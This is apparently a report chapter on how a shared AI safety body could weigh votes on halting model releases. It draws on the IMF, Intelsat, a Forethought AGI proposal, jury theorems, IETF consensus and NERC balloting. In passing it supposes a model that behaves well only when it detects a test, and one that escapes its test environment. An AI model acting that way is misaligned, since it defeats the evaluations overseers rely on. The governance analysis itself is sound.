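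Luxembourg also belonged to a close union with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three countries settled their position by majority and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would be decisive whenever its two partners disagreed and exactly two of the three large countries voted yes. The probability of that is 3 in 16, the same as Belgium's with or without the arrangement. A small developer with a useless vote could gain influence through a similar pact with two others, though it would sometimes have to vote against its own view.

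Later enlargements changed members' power in ways that could not be predicted from the vote totals. When the Community grew in 1973, France's votes rose from four to ten and Luxembourg's only from one to two, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, so Luxembourg lost weight relative to France. Yet Felsenthal and Machover found that Luxembourg gained power in 1973, and again in 1981 and 1995, which they attributed mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. A body that wants to know which members lose power to a newcomer therefore has to calculate each member's power before and after the newcomer joins.

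### The IMF and the cost of old weights

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and has 191 member countries. Each member pays in a quota that reflects its place in the world economy. The IMF's *Governance Structure* explains that every member receives the same number of basic votes, plus further votes in proportion to its quota. The basic votes are too few to change much. The United States holds 17.42% of the quotas and 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*. An AI body could also give every member a few basic votes and allocate the rest in proportion to fees or compute.

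Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but major ones need 85% of all votes. The United States can block a major decision alone because the other 190 members together have only 83.51%. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, which calculated Banzhaf indices for 1999, found that American power over ordinary decisions was well above the country's 17% weight, but that the special supermajorities limited it. As with firm A in the five-firm example, a high threshold lets the largest member block any decision but means it needs the support of nearly every other member to pass one.

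A current dispute shows that the United States can exercise its veto without voting against anything, simply by not consenting. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, to take effect once members holding 85% of the quotas had consented. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2025) records that 132 members with 72.78% had done so by 29 October 2025. The United States had not, and without it the total could not have exceeded 82.58%. In April 2026 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the increase, according to Fitzgerald's *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (2026). The following month the IMF extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026.

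The weights are also hard to update. China has the world's second-largest economy, but its quota is 6.40%, slightly below Japan's 6.47%. The pending increase would not change that, because it raises every quota by the same proportion. *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*, in The Business Times, reports that US and other Western officials have resisted giving China more votes, arguing that there is no consensus on a realignment and that China lacks transparency. In a shared safety body, weights fixed at the founding would go out of date, as founders' seats do, and members with more votes than their position justified would have good reason to block a revision. A formula that recalculated votes each year would avoid this, if members could agree on the figures that go into it.

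Weighted votes seem to keep the largest member inside. The Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, and GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* links the Fund's appeal to US influence there. That influence extends well beyond formal votes, which are rare because the executive board normally decides by consensus. Under American pressure, the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender, and member countries reportedly felt they should avoid raising climate at all. Power indices don't measure this informal influence. A large AI developer that can block a safety body's budget might likewise get its way on other matters without a vote.

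### Intelsat's votes by use

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system, weighted its member countries' votes by how much they used the system. Members also invested capital and earned returns on it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, sets out the rules in detail.

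There was no satellite traffic to measure at the start, so the founders estimated use from international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members reduced everyone's share, but the rules capped the newcomers' combined votes at 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. If AI developers' votes depended on their number of users, they could similarly argue over who counts as a user. Counting everyone who sees an AI summary in a search result would favour Google, while counting only paying subscribers would favour companies such as OpenAI.

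The allies got some protection in return. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% together, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. If the other three allies sided with the Americans, the Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

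Permanent terms replaced these interim ones in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, so it could no longer outvote everyone else. The United States had expected to lose influence. It had accepted later negotiations in exchange for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. The new terms also weighted votes differently in different organs. Each country had one vote in an assembly of member states, while votes in the meeting of the organisations that had invested were weighted by use. A safety body could divide decisions the same way, with equal votes on its constitution and weighted votes on its budget.

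A cap of this kind would stop one AI developer from controlling a body just because it had grown fastest. The developer would object that it was paying for influence it did not receive. Intelsat's history suggests that a dominant member is more likely to accept a cap if the cap takes effect later and if the member doubts its lead will last.

### Two counts at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses the third kind of rule. Its Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails on a matter of substance, any member can demand a formal vote, and the proposal needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that together have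 made 60% of all contributions. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) contains these rules.

Under this rule, the donors and the recipients can each block the other, so neither group can decide alone how the money is spent.

In the five-firm example, requiring a minimum number of firms as well as a share of the votes gives small members more power. With a 60% vote threshold alone, 13 coalitions pass and the Banzhaf indices are 48, 22, 22, 4 and 4%. If a proposal also needs three of the five firms, 11 coalitions pass and the indices become 36, 20, 20, 12 and 12%. D and E are each decisive in three coalitions instead of one. The added requirement removes only two of the 13 passing coalitions, the pairs AB and AC. For AI developers, this looks like a reasonable compromise between equal and weighted votes.

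Under a double majority, the members still have to agree on a measure for the weighted count, and a small change in that measure can give one firm a veto. In the example, Firm A has exactly 40% of the votes, so the other four can just reach 60% without it. At 41%, A could block any decision. A double majority also gives opponents two ways to block a proposal, by rallying enough firms or enough weight. It therefore suits votes on changing the rules better than urgent votes on holding back a model.

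The Facility counts all contributions since its pilot phase, so a country that paid a lot in the early years keeps its weight even if it later pays little. In an AI body, the same method would favour the founders long after newer firms had begun paying most of the costs. The Facility also lets a Council member who represents several countries cast each country's vote separately. Under a similar rule, small developers that share a director could vote differently from one another, which they couldn't do if the director had a single vote.

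### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed Intelsat's rules as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at essentially all economically useful work. MacAskill and Hadshar argued in 2025 that weighted votes with supermajorities could leave the United States in control and still give its allies real influence. They left the vote shares for later work.

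Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposed a specific split of equity, with a warning that the details were almost certainly wrong. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own, and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. Companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI might build the models under contract, but any equity they held would carry no votes.

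Most decisions would need a simple majority. On those, the United States would have 52% of the voting weight but all of the voting power, because its vote alone would settle every result. The proposal explicitly accepts this in exchange for American participation and faster decisions.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founding members. Together, the nine founders hold 67% of the votes, barely enough to meet the first requirement. If one of them dissented, the United States would probably have to find support among later members.

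That check depends on which shares count in the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, countries would hold the other 77%, and the United States would have 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. The only remaining restraint would be the founders' separate approval, which four of the nine could block. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that condition out of its voting rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it would undo most of the protection that the supermajority is supposed to give the allies.

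Forethought acknowledges that nine rich countries would make decisions that affect everyone. It calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. It also acknowledges that a single project could concentrate power, and that involving many governments could make the project slow and harder to keep secure. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable.

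China's membership is another difficulty. The proposal invites China to join, but not as a founder, and because the United States would hold more than 50% of the votes, China's vote could never decide an ordinary matter. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in May 2026 that the company would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). To attract China, any such body would have to offer it more say than this proposal does, or something other than votes.

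The comparison with satellites is also weaker on timing. The allies could accept American control of Intelsat in 1964 because they expected better terms within a few years. The terms in Forethought's draft are also interim and would be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But the promise of a fairer vote later would be worth much less if the first country to control AGI gained a lasting advantage. The proposal would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could use the models until two-thirds of the founders agreed.

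## Thresholds, vetoes and the outcome when no vote passes

A high voting threshold favors whatever happens when a vote fails, so the choice of that default matters as much as the threshold. If a shared safety body needs four of its five members to stop a release, two members who disagree can allow the release, whereas two members can block it if the body needs four votes to permit it.

Changing only the default outcome can remove a veto, even if decisions still require consensus. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling in a dispute took effect only if all member countries agreed to adopt it, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995 its successor, the World Trade Organization, has adopted rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. However, appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States blocked appointments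 until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. This in effect restored the loser's veto, because a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing against it.

### Five firms vote on stopping a model

Suppose five firms test a model and vote independently on whether to stop its release. Each votes to stop with probability 0.7 if the model is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. If the model is unsafe, exactly three firms vote to stop with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, because there are ten ways to pick three firms from five. Exactly four do so with probability 36.0%, and all five with probability 16.8%. The probability that at least three vote to stop an unsafe model is therefore 83.7%.

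The table gives the results for every threshold, and also applies them to 1,000 models of which 100 are unsafe.

| Votes needed to stop | Votes needed to release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped | Unsafe models released, of 100 | Safe models stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 67.2% | 0.2 | 605 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.9% | 26.3% | 3.1 | 236 |
| 3 | 3 | 83.7% | 5.8% | 16.3 | 52 |
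| 4 | 2 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 47.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 16.8% | 0.03% | 83.2 | 0.3 |

A majority vote stops more unsafe models and fewer safe ones than a single firm, which would stop 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. If stopping a model takes four of the five votes, the firms together still stop fewer safe models than a single firm would, but they also stop fewer unsafe ones.

The first two columns describe the same rule only if everyone votes, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the default. Suppose one firm has not finished its tests by release day and abstains. If a halt needs four votes, all four remaining firms must support it, and the share of unsafe models stopped falls from 52.8% to 24.0%. If a release needs four votes, the share of safe models released falls from 73.7% to 41.0%.

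### Which mistake costs more

The best threshold depends on how much harm an unsafe release does compared with a needless halt. Lowering the threshold from three stop votes to two catches 13 more of the 100 unsafe models but stops 184 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if one unsafe release does more harm than about 14 needless halts. Lowering it again to one catches only about three more unsafe models and stops another 369 safe ones, so an unsafe release would have to do more harm than 130 needless halts. Raising the threshold from three to four makes sense only if an unsafe release does less harm than about 1.5 needless halts.

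These cut-offs also depend on how common unsafe models are. If one model in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to be about 153 times as harmful as a needless halt before requiring two stop votes to halt a release became better than requiring three. A developer and a critic could therefore agree on how reliable the tests are but still want different thresholds, because they disagree about how likely or serious an accident is.

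A single threshold for every decision is hard to defend on these figures. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, which justifies letting fewer objectors block the publication of weights. A needless two-week halt also does much less harm than an indefinite one, so a body could reasonably let two firms impose a short halt and require three to extend it.

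### Votes that rest on the same evidence

A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 explains the advantage of five voters over one. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Nine firms like those in the example would stop 90.1% of unsafe models and 2.0% of safe ones by majority vote. The theorem supports adding competent testers whether the vote is to release a model or to halt it, but gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

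The weak assumption is that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that secret ballots don't ensure this, because voters who never influence one another can still rely on the same evidence or methods. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. AI developers share both evidence and methods. For example, if all five firms use the same test suite, and the model behaves well only when it detects a test, all five may approve it.

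Suppose the firms all vote as one shared test report recommends half the time, and the report is as accurate as a single firm. A majority then stops 76.8% of unsafe models instead of 83.7%, and 12.9% of safe ones instead of 5.8%. If the firms always follow the report, every threshold stops 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, and four of the five votes add nothing. A body would gain more from paying for a second, different test than from admitting a sixth member that reads the same report.

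Holding more of the firms' shared circumstances fixed makes their remaining errors more independent, but this does not solve the problem. Some of those circumstances mislead everyone, so each firm is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Its entry rejects the claim that very large groups become infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

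Commercial interest biases votes both for and against release. If the developer always votes to release its own model and the other four members vote honestly, a rule requiring three votes to stop a release stops 65.2% of unsafe models. If a rival always votes to stop and the other four vote honestly, the same rule stops 91.6% of unsafe models but also 18.1% of safe ones, three times as many as when all five vote honestly. If one vote were enough to stop a release, this rival would stop every model. Recusal could remove the developer's vote, but the other firms on the board may all be competitors.

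Leniency could do more damage than rivalry. Firms that expect their own models to be reviewed may go easy on one another. Suppose this lowers each firm's probability of voting to stop an unsafe model to 0.4. A majority vote among five firms then stops 31.7% of such models, and a majority vote among nine stops only 26.7%. This reverses Condorcet's result, as adding voters makes the body less reliable.

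### When a firm votes against its own tests

So far the honest firms have voted according to their own test results. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed why jurors might not vote according to their own evidence, even when they all want the correct verdict. A strategic juror considers what the other votes would imply if their own vote decided the case. When a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote is decisive only if everyone else has voted to convict. Those votes are evidence of guilt, and they can outweigh the juror's own doubts. In their model, unanimity can lead to frequent wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict the innocent more often.

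This argument applies to a body that needs all five votes to stop a model. A firm whose tests came back clean can change the result only if the other four have voted to stop. If those four votes reflect honest tests and one model in ten is unsafe, the model is 86% likely to be unsafe despite the firm's clean result, so the firm should vote to stop.

When one vote is enough to stop a release, a firm with an alarming test result changes the outcome only if the other four have voted to release. If those four voted honestly, the model has less than a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the firm may decide that its own test was a false alarm.

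Once every firm reasons this way, each vote is weaker evidence of that firm's test results. The table compares honest voting with strategic voting when the firms all consider an unsafe release ten times as bad as a needless halt and do not talk before the vote. The strategic figures are for the case where no firm could improve the expected result by changing only its own behaviour.

| Votes needed to stop | Unsafe models stopped: honest | Unsafe models stopped: strategic | Safe models stopped: honest | Safe models stopped: strategic |
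|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 57.3% | 0.03% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 89.4% | 67.2% | 42.0% |

When five votes are needed to stop a model, firms that vote strategically catch more unsafe models, but as a group they still catch fewer than a single firm would, and they stop almost as many safe ones. With nine firms and a unanimous rule, the share of safe models stopped rises to 21.7%. Under a majority rule, no firm has a reason to vote against its own evidence, because the others are evenly split whenever its vote matters.

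The last row is the most worrying for safety. When firms vote strategically, about one unsafe model in ten gets through under the rule that lets any member stop a release, even though that rule looks like the most cautious one available. Each firm that finds a problem votes to stop only about half the time. At these costs, strategic voting still reduces total harm, since the one-vote rule is too cautious to begin with. But it does so because firms hold back warnings, and those warnings do not appear in the voting record.

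People do vote strategically, at least in laboratories. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put subjects in groups of three or six, under majority or unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The model fit these individual votes well, but group decisions differed from its predictions. This is a reason to trust the direction of the effect on a single voter more than the exact percentages above.

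Discussion before the vote can remove the problem, because firms that have seen one another's test results no longer have to infer them from hypothetical votes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the models of strategic voting to include communication and mistrials. Competitors may be less candid than jurors, so a body should probably require each firm to file its results before learning how the others intend to vote.

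### When any one firm can act alone

Without a shared body, each developer decides for itself. Suppose five firms have each built a similar unsafe model, and each releases its own if its tests look clean, which happens with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of them releases is 83.2%. The rule that needs five votes to stop a release has the same failure rate, because in both cases one mistaken judgment that the model is safe is enough to allow a release. If a single release spreads the dangerous capability to everyone, the caution of the other four firms does little to prevent harm.

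Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several agents who want only the common good each estimate the value of an action that any of them can take. Their errors are random and unbiased, but the agent with the highest estimate is the one who acts. If the errors are normally distributed and the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, the action has about a 50% chance of going ahead when four agents can take it, compared with about 16% when only one can.

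Agents can correct for this without talking to each other. Each should ask how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, a single agent should go ahead if its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, the estimate should be above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it should be above 1. A developer considering whether to publish its model's weights should likewise treat its rivals' restraint as evidence against publishing, if they have comparable models and are holding back out of caution rather than for profit.

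Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. When an action needs every member's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides, and too few good actions happen. Letting each firm decide alone on a release produces too many releases, but giving each firm a veto over releases produces too few, and a veto over joint halts likewise produces too few halts. Their model favours a majority vote in all these cases because the result then follows the middle estimate instead of an extreme one. In their five-agent simulation, majority voting came close to the best possible payoff.

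Thresholds and vetoes do not settle who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to take an action may exclude people who decided long ago that it was too dangerous to prepare for. In a safety body, this rule would leave out a laboratory that had stopped building frontier models for safety reasons. It may be fair, however, to exclude a participant that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that participant would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself.

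Some historical cases support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably opposed leaking them. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, but suggest that people may remember its successes better than its failures. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites the historical record as a reason to reject the general warning against unilateral action. A sensible compromise for AI developers is to let any member report a danger without a vote, unless the report itself would help an attacker, but to require a vote for irreversible releases.

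### Consensus when money is at stake

Many technical bodies work by consensus rather than formal votes, which gives each objector some power to delay. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires "rough consensus". This means support from well over 51% of active participants, and the chair of each working group decides whether the group has reached it.

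In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested whether this process slowed as the internet became commercial. The figures here come from the working-paper version (Simcoe 2010). He collected 2,601 proposals that working groups had revised at least once between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he measured the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

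Commercial groups may also handle harder technical problems than academic groups, which would make a simple comparison of the two misleading. Simcoe therefore used the informational and experimental papers that IETF working groups also publish as a second comparison. These papers go through the same process as standards but carry no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty alone made commercial groups slow, both their standards and these papers should have taken longer.

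Only the standards did. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison papers. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months, and the average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the analysis put the effect between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, or roughly four months to a year over the whole rise.

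This is good evidence that commercial stakes slow consensus down, but not that the delay was wasteful. Simcoe did not measure what users gained or lost, and in his theory extra bargaining can produce better standards. Authors from universities and non-profits also faced longer delays, about five months in his main estimate, perhaps because they had fewer concessions to offer. That result is less secure, since it shrank and lost statistical significance when he compared proposals within the same working group.

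A safety standard would probably cause similar fights, because it can force one developer to redesign its safeguards while a rival already complies. Until members agree, the default applies. If that default lets developers release under their own rules, the firm that objects to the standard benefits from every month of discussion. The firm with a finished model has the strongest reason to compromise if releases must wait for the standard. A safety body could also handle urgent information the way the IETF handles unendorsed papers, by publishing a tester's findings under the tester's name without first agreeing on what they mean.

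*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting can help select the better proposal if those who know theirs is good hold out longer. But the harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of a better choice, and an immediate random choice sometimes does better. The paper also considers letting a neutral party without inside knowledge break the deadlock. A safety body could set a date after which an independent chair chooses between the remaining proposals.

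### The Security Council's veto

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members, and a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If a proposal fails, the Council does not act. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to protect what it or an ally is already doing, much as a developer with the right to block halts could use it to protect a planned release.

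Permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto for their own interests and those of their allies. The Soviet Union blocked applications for UN membership in the early years, the United States has blocked resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Bostrom and colleagues note that some vetoes may also reflect honest disagreement. When the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks. An outsider can't easily tell which motive led to a veto. A developer that vetoes a halt could likewise always question the evidence.

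Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of that dispute, but it may vote on enforcement, such as sanctions or military action. A member can therefore vote on the decisions that would harm it most. An AI body would repeat this arrangement if it made a developer abstain on safety recommendations but let it veto a halt to its own work.

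The Security Council veto survives mainly because the most powerful states would not have joined the UN without it and will not give it up. The United States can block IMF decisions that require 85% of the vote because of the same bargain. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days. The debate cannot overturn the veto, but the member that cast it can expect to be asked publicly for its reasons. A safety body could easily copy this by requiring a written explanation of any veto, omitting only details that would help an attacker.

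### Reserved matters and deadlock in joint ventures

A joint venture is a business owned by two or more companies, which often compete in other markets. Its shareholders' agreement usually lists reserved matters, which are decisions that need the consent of every partner or of a named partner. These often include changing the venture's constitution, issuing shares, large loans, selling the business and contracts between the venture and one of its owners. The board or the managers make everyday decisions, so a minority partner has some protection but can't veto everything.

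A safety body could sensibly let members veto changes to its constitution, higher fees and the disclosure of trade secrets. Developers would probably ask for a veto over any decision about their own models as well. Each firm could then block a halt to its own models, even if the rest of the voting rule required only a majority.

Joint-venture agreements also set out what happens when partners can't agree. A dispute commonly goes first to the partners' chief executives, then perhaps to a mediator, or to an independent expert if it concerns a technical fact. Some agreements give the chair a casting vote. If the partners can't agree on a budget, last year's figure often carries over, sometimes adjusted for inflation, so that the venture can keep paying its staff.

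If nothing else works, one partner may have to buy the other out. Under a "Russian roulette" clause, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. A partner that names too low a price risks having to sell at it, which encourages a fair offer. The clause favours whichever partner can raise the money faster, and the threat of using it may be enough to settle a dispute.

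Only some of these methods suit a vote on a model. Developers shouldn't be able to buy out a rival's safety objection. Chief executives can settle a dispute about fees, but on a release they have the same commercial interests as the directors they appointed. An independent expert is more promising for narrow questions, such as whether a misconfigured test caused the model to attack outside computers. A continuing budget would also stop a member from closing the testing team by refusing to approve its funding.

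An intermediate default could work better than either extreme. If the five firms deadlock, the developer might release the model to a limited group of customers while an outside expert repeats the disputed test. This would suit a model that is risky only in some uses, but not one that has already broken out of its test environment.

### Halts that expire

An emergency rule lets someone act before the board can meet. Suppose the body's director can order a seven-day halt to a release if two testers provide written evidence of a dangerous flaw. The director sends the evidence to the board within 24 hours, and the board votes by the sixth day. If three of the five members confirm the halt, it continues for thirty days. Otherwise it lapses, and the developer may release the system.

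The rule keeps the model unreleased for a week or until the board acts, whichever comes first. A developer therefore cannot win by stalling early in the week, but stalling helps again as the deadline approaches, because release then becomes the default again. A quorum requirement would give directors who want the release a reason to stay away, so the rules should allow written votes and settle emergencies by a majority of the votes cast.

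Suppose staff would order a halt for 90% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones, and their errors are independent of the firms' votes. If the board confirms halts by majority, 75.3% of unsafe models stay stopped after the first week, but only 1.7% of safe ones. Most false alarms delay a developer by a week instead of months. But the board on its own would stop 83.7% of unsafe models, because it would also catch some that the staff missed. Board members therefore also need the right to propose halts themselves.

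If the halt instead continued until the board lifted it, the staff would have much more power. Three of the five members would have to vote for release, and a tied or postponed vote would leave the halt in place. This rule could suit flaws that might cause irreversible harm. For less serious findings, a halt that lapses protects developers from a cautious director and a slow board.

Courts and legislatures use similar time limits. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or that side agrees to a longer period. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end the use of US forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that they did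 not amount to hostilities. A developer could similarly argue, for example, that early access for paying customers is a test rather than a release.

The rules should therefore define which uses of a model must stop and when the seven days begin. They should also require new evidence for a second order. Otherwise, the director could renew the halt on the same evidence each time it lapsed, even if the board had refused to confirm it. Staff could still act if the testers found another flaw.

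## Voting by interest group on safety standards

Under interest-group voting, an organisation sorts its voters into categories, such as producers, users, public authorities and independent experts, and caps each category's share of the votes or counts its votes separately. A higher threshold can't replace this, because developers who are lenient about one another's models will be lenient whether a decision needs three votes or five. Adding voters who aren't developers helps only if the developers can't outvote them.

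### The one-third cap

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the US organisations that write technical standards and sets procedures for them. A group called the consensus body votes on each standard. According to ANSI (2025), the historical criterion for balance is that no interest category makes up more than one-third of a consensus body that votes on safety standards. For other standards, the criterion is only that no category has a majority.

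If no interest group may hold more than one-third of the seats, developers could hold four seats on a 12-member committee writing a test for dangerous AI models. If the test needs two-thirds of the votes, those four could not block it alone, because the other eight members could pass it, but they could block it with one ally. The Frontier Model Forum's six directors all represent developers, so it would need at least 12 more directors from other groups to meet the one-third limit.

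The cap may go unenforced, because ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an interested party claims in writing that one category, person or organisation dominated the process. A start-up that rents its computing power from a large developer might hesitate to file such a claim. The cap also allows two categories to act together, so developers and their cloud suppliers could fill eight of the 12 seats and pass whatever they agreed on.

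The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, has a stricter principle. Under its *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), no two interest categories may dominate the process, and no single category may be able to defeat a proposal.

### How the electricity industry counts a ballot

NERC's standards cover matters such as preparing power plants for freezing weather. The industry votes on the standards first, and they become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) lists ten segments of voters, including transmission owners, generators, regional grid operators, large customers, small customers and government bodies.

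NERC (2025) describes its balloting process in a white paper on reforming it. NERC posts a draft standard for at least 45 days of comment. Registered voters can join the ballot pool for that standard in the first 30 days, and the pool votes in the last ten. At least 75% of the pool must respond to reach a quorum. Abstentions count towards the quorum but not towards the result.

NERC then calculates each segment's yes share by dividing its yes votes by the sum of its yes votes and the no votes that came with a comment. It doesn't count a no vote without a comment. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of 1. In a smaller segment, each counted vote adds 0.1, so a segment with four has a weight of 0.4. To pass, a standard needs two-thirds of the total weight of the segments that voted.

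In this invented ballot, four segments vote and every no vote comes with a comment.

| Segment | Yes | No | Segment weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 54 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Generators | 8 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Large customers | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Small customers | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Total | 68 | 26 | 3.4 | 1.90 |

The standard wins 68 of 94 votes, or 72%, which would be enough on a raw count. It fails because it wins only 1.9 out of 3.4, or 56%, when votes are counted by segment. The transmission owners supply most of the yes votes, but they count as one segment however many of them join. Each small customer's vote weighs six times as much as a transmission owner's.

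The comment rule could reverse this result. If 10 of the 12 generators that voted no had left no comment, NERC would count the generators as 8 to 2 in favour. Weighted approval would rise to 68%, and the standard would pass even though no one had changed sides. Drafters can use the comments to fix the standard, but opponents with too few staff to write them lose their votes.

NERC's quorum, like the one in the seven-developer example, can also let opponents defeat a standard by not voting. In one of NERC's hypothetical examples, a standard with 83% weighted approval fails because only 64% of the ballot pool responded. Transmission owners account for 75 of the absentees, more than half. If all 75 had voted no with comments, the ballot would have reached its quorum and the standard would have passed with 74% weighted approval.

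If all ten segments have full weight, three that vote no unanimously cannot stop a standard, but four can, because the other six supply only 60% of the weighted vote. But four of NERC's segments have never reached full weight. If those four had a weight of 0.5 each, three full-weight segments could block a standard.

The reduced weight stops a single voter in a nearly empty segment from controlling a tenth of the result. But in a small organisation, every segment can have fewer than ten voters, in which case every vote weighs 0.1 and the outcome is the same as on a raw count. In an AI body with seven developers, five independent testers and four public authorities, the developers would have 44% of the weight. The body could fix this by giving full weight to any segment with at least three voters, which would reduce the developers' share to a third.

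A failed ballot usually leads to a revised draft, another comment period and another vote. Once the drafters stop making substantive changes, NERC normally holds a final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless members change them. The board and then FERC must still approve the standard.

### When voters rejected what the regulator had ordered

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries commonly connect to the grid through inverters, which can trip during a disturbance and take many sites offline at once. FERC directed NERC to write a standard requiring them to stay connected, or "ride through" the disturbance, and to file it by 4 November 2024. The industry repeatedly voted it down. In the ballot that closed on 12 August 2024, it failed with 52.89%, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024). In a ballot held on the same dates,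 voters approved a related standard on analysing and correcting inverter problems with 76.11%.

Under Section 321 of NERC's rules, its board may take special action when a ballot pool has failed to approve a standard that adequately addresses a regulator's directive, as NERC explains in a memo on the ride-through standard. The board did so in August 2024, for the first time according to the title of NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024). NERC later submitted the standard to FERC, which approved it the following July (FERC, 2025).

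The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that a revised version passed in July 2026 with 88.12%. That is a large change in two years, but it may not mean that the opponents changed their minds. In 2024, a no vote delayed the new requirements. By 2026, FERC had approved them, so a no vote would only have kept the earlier version in place.

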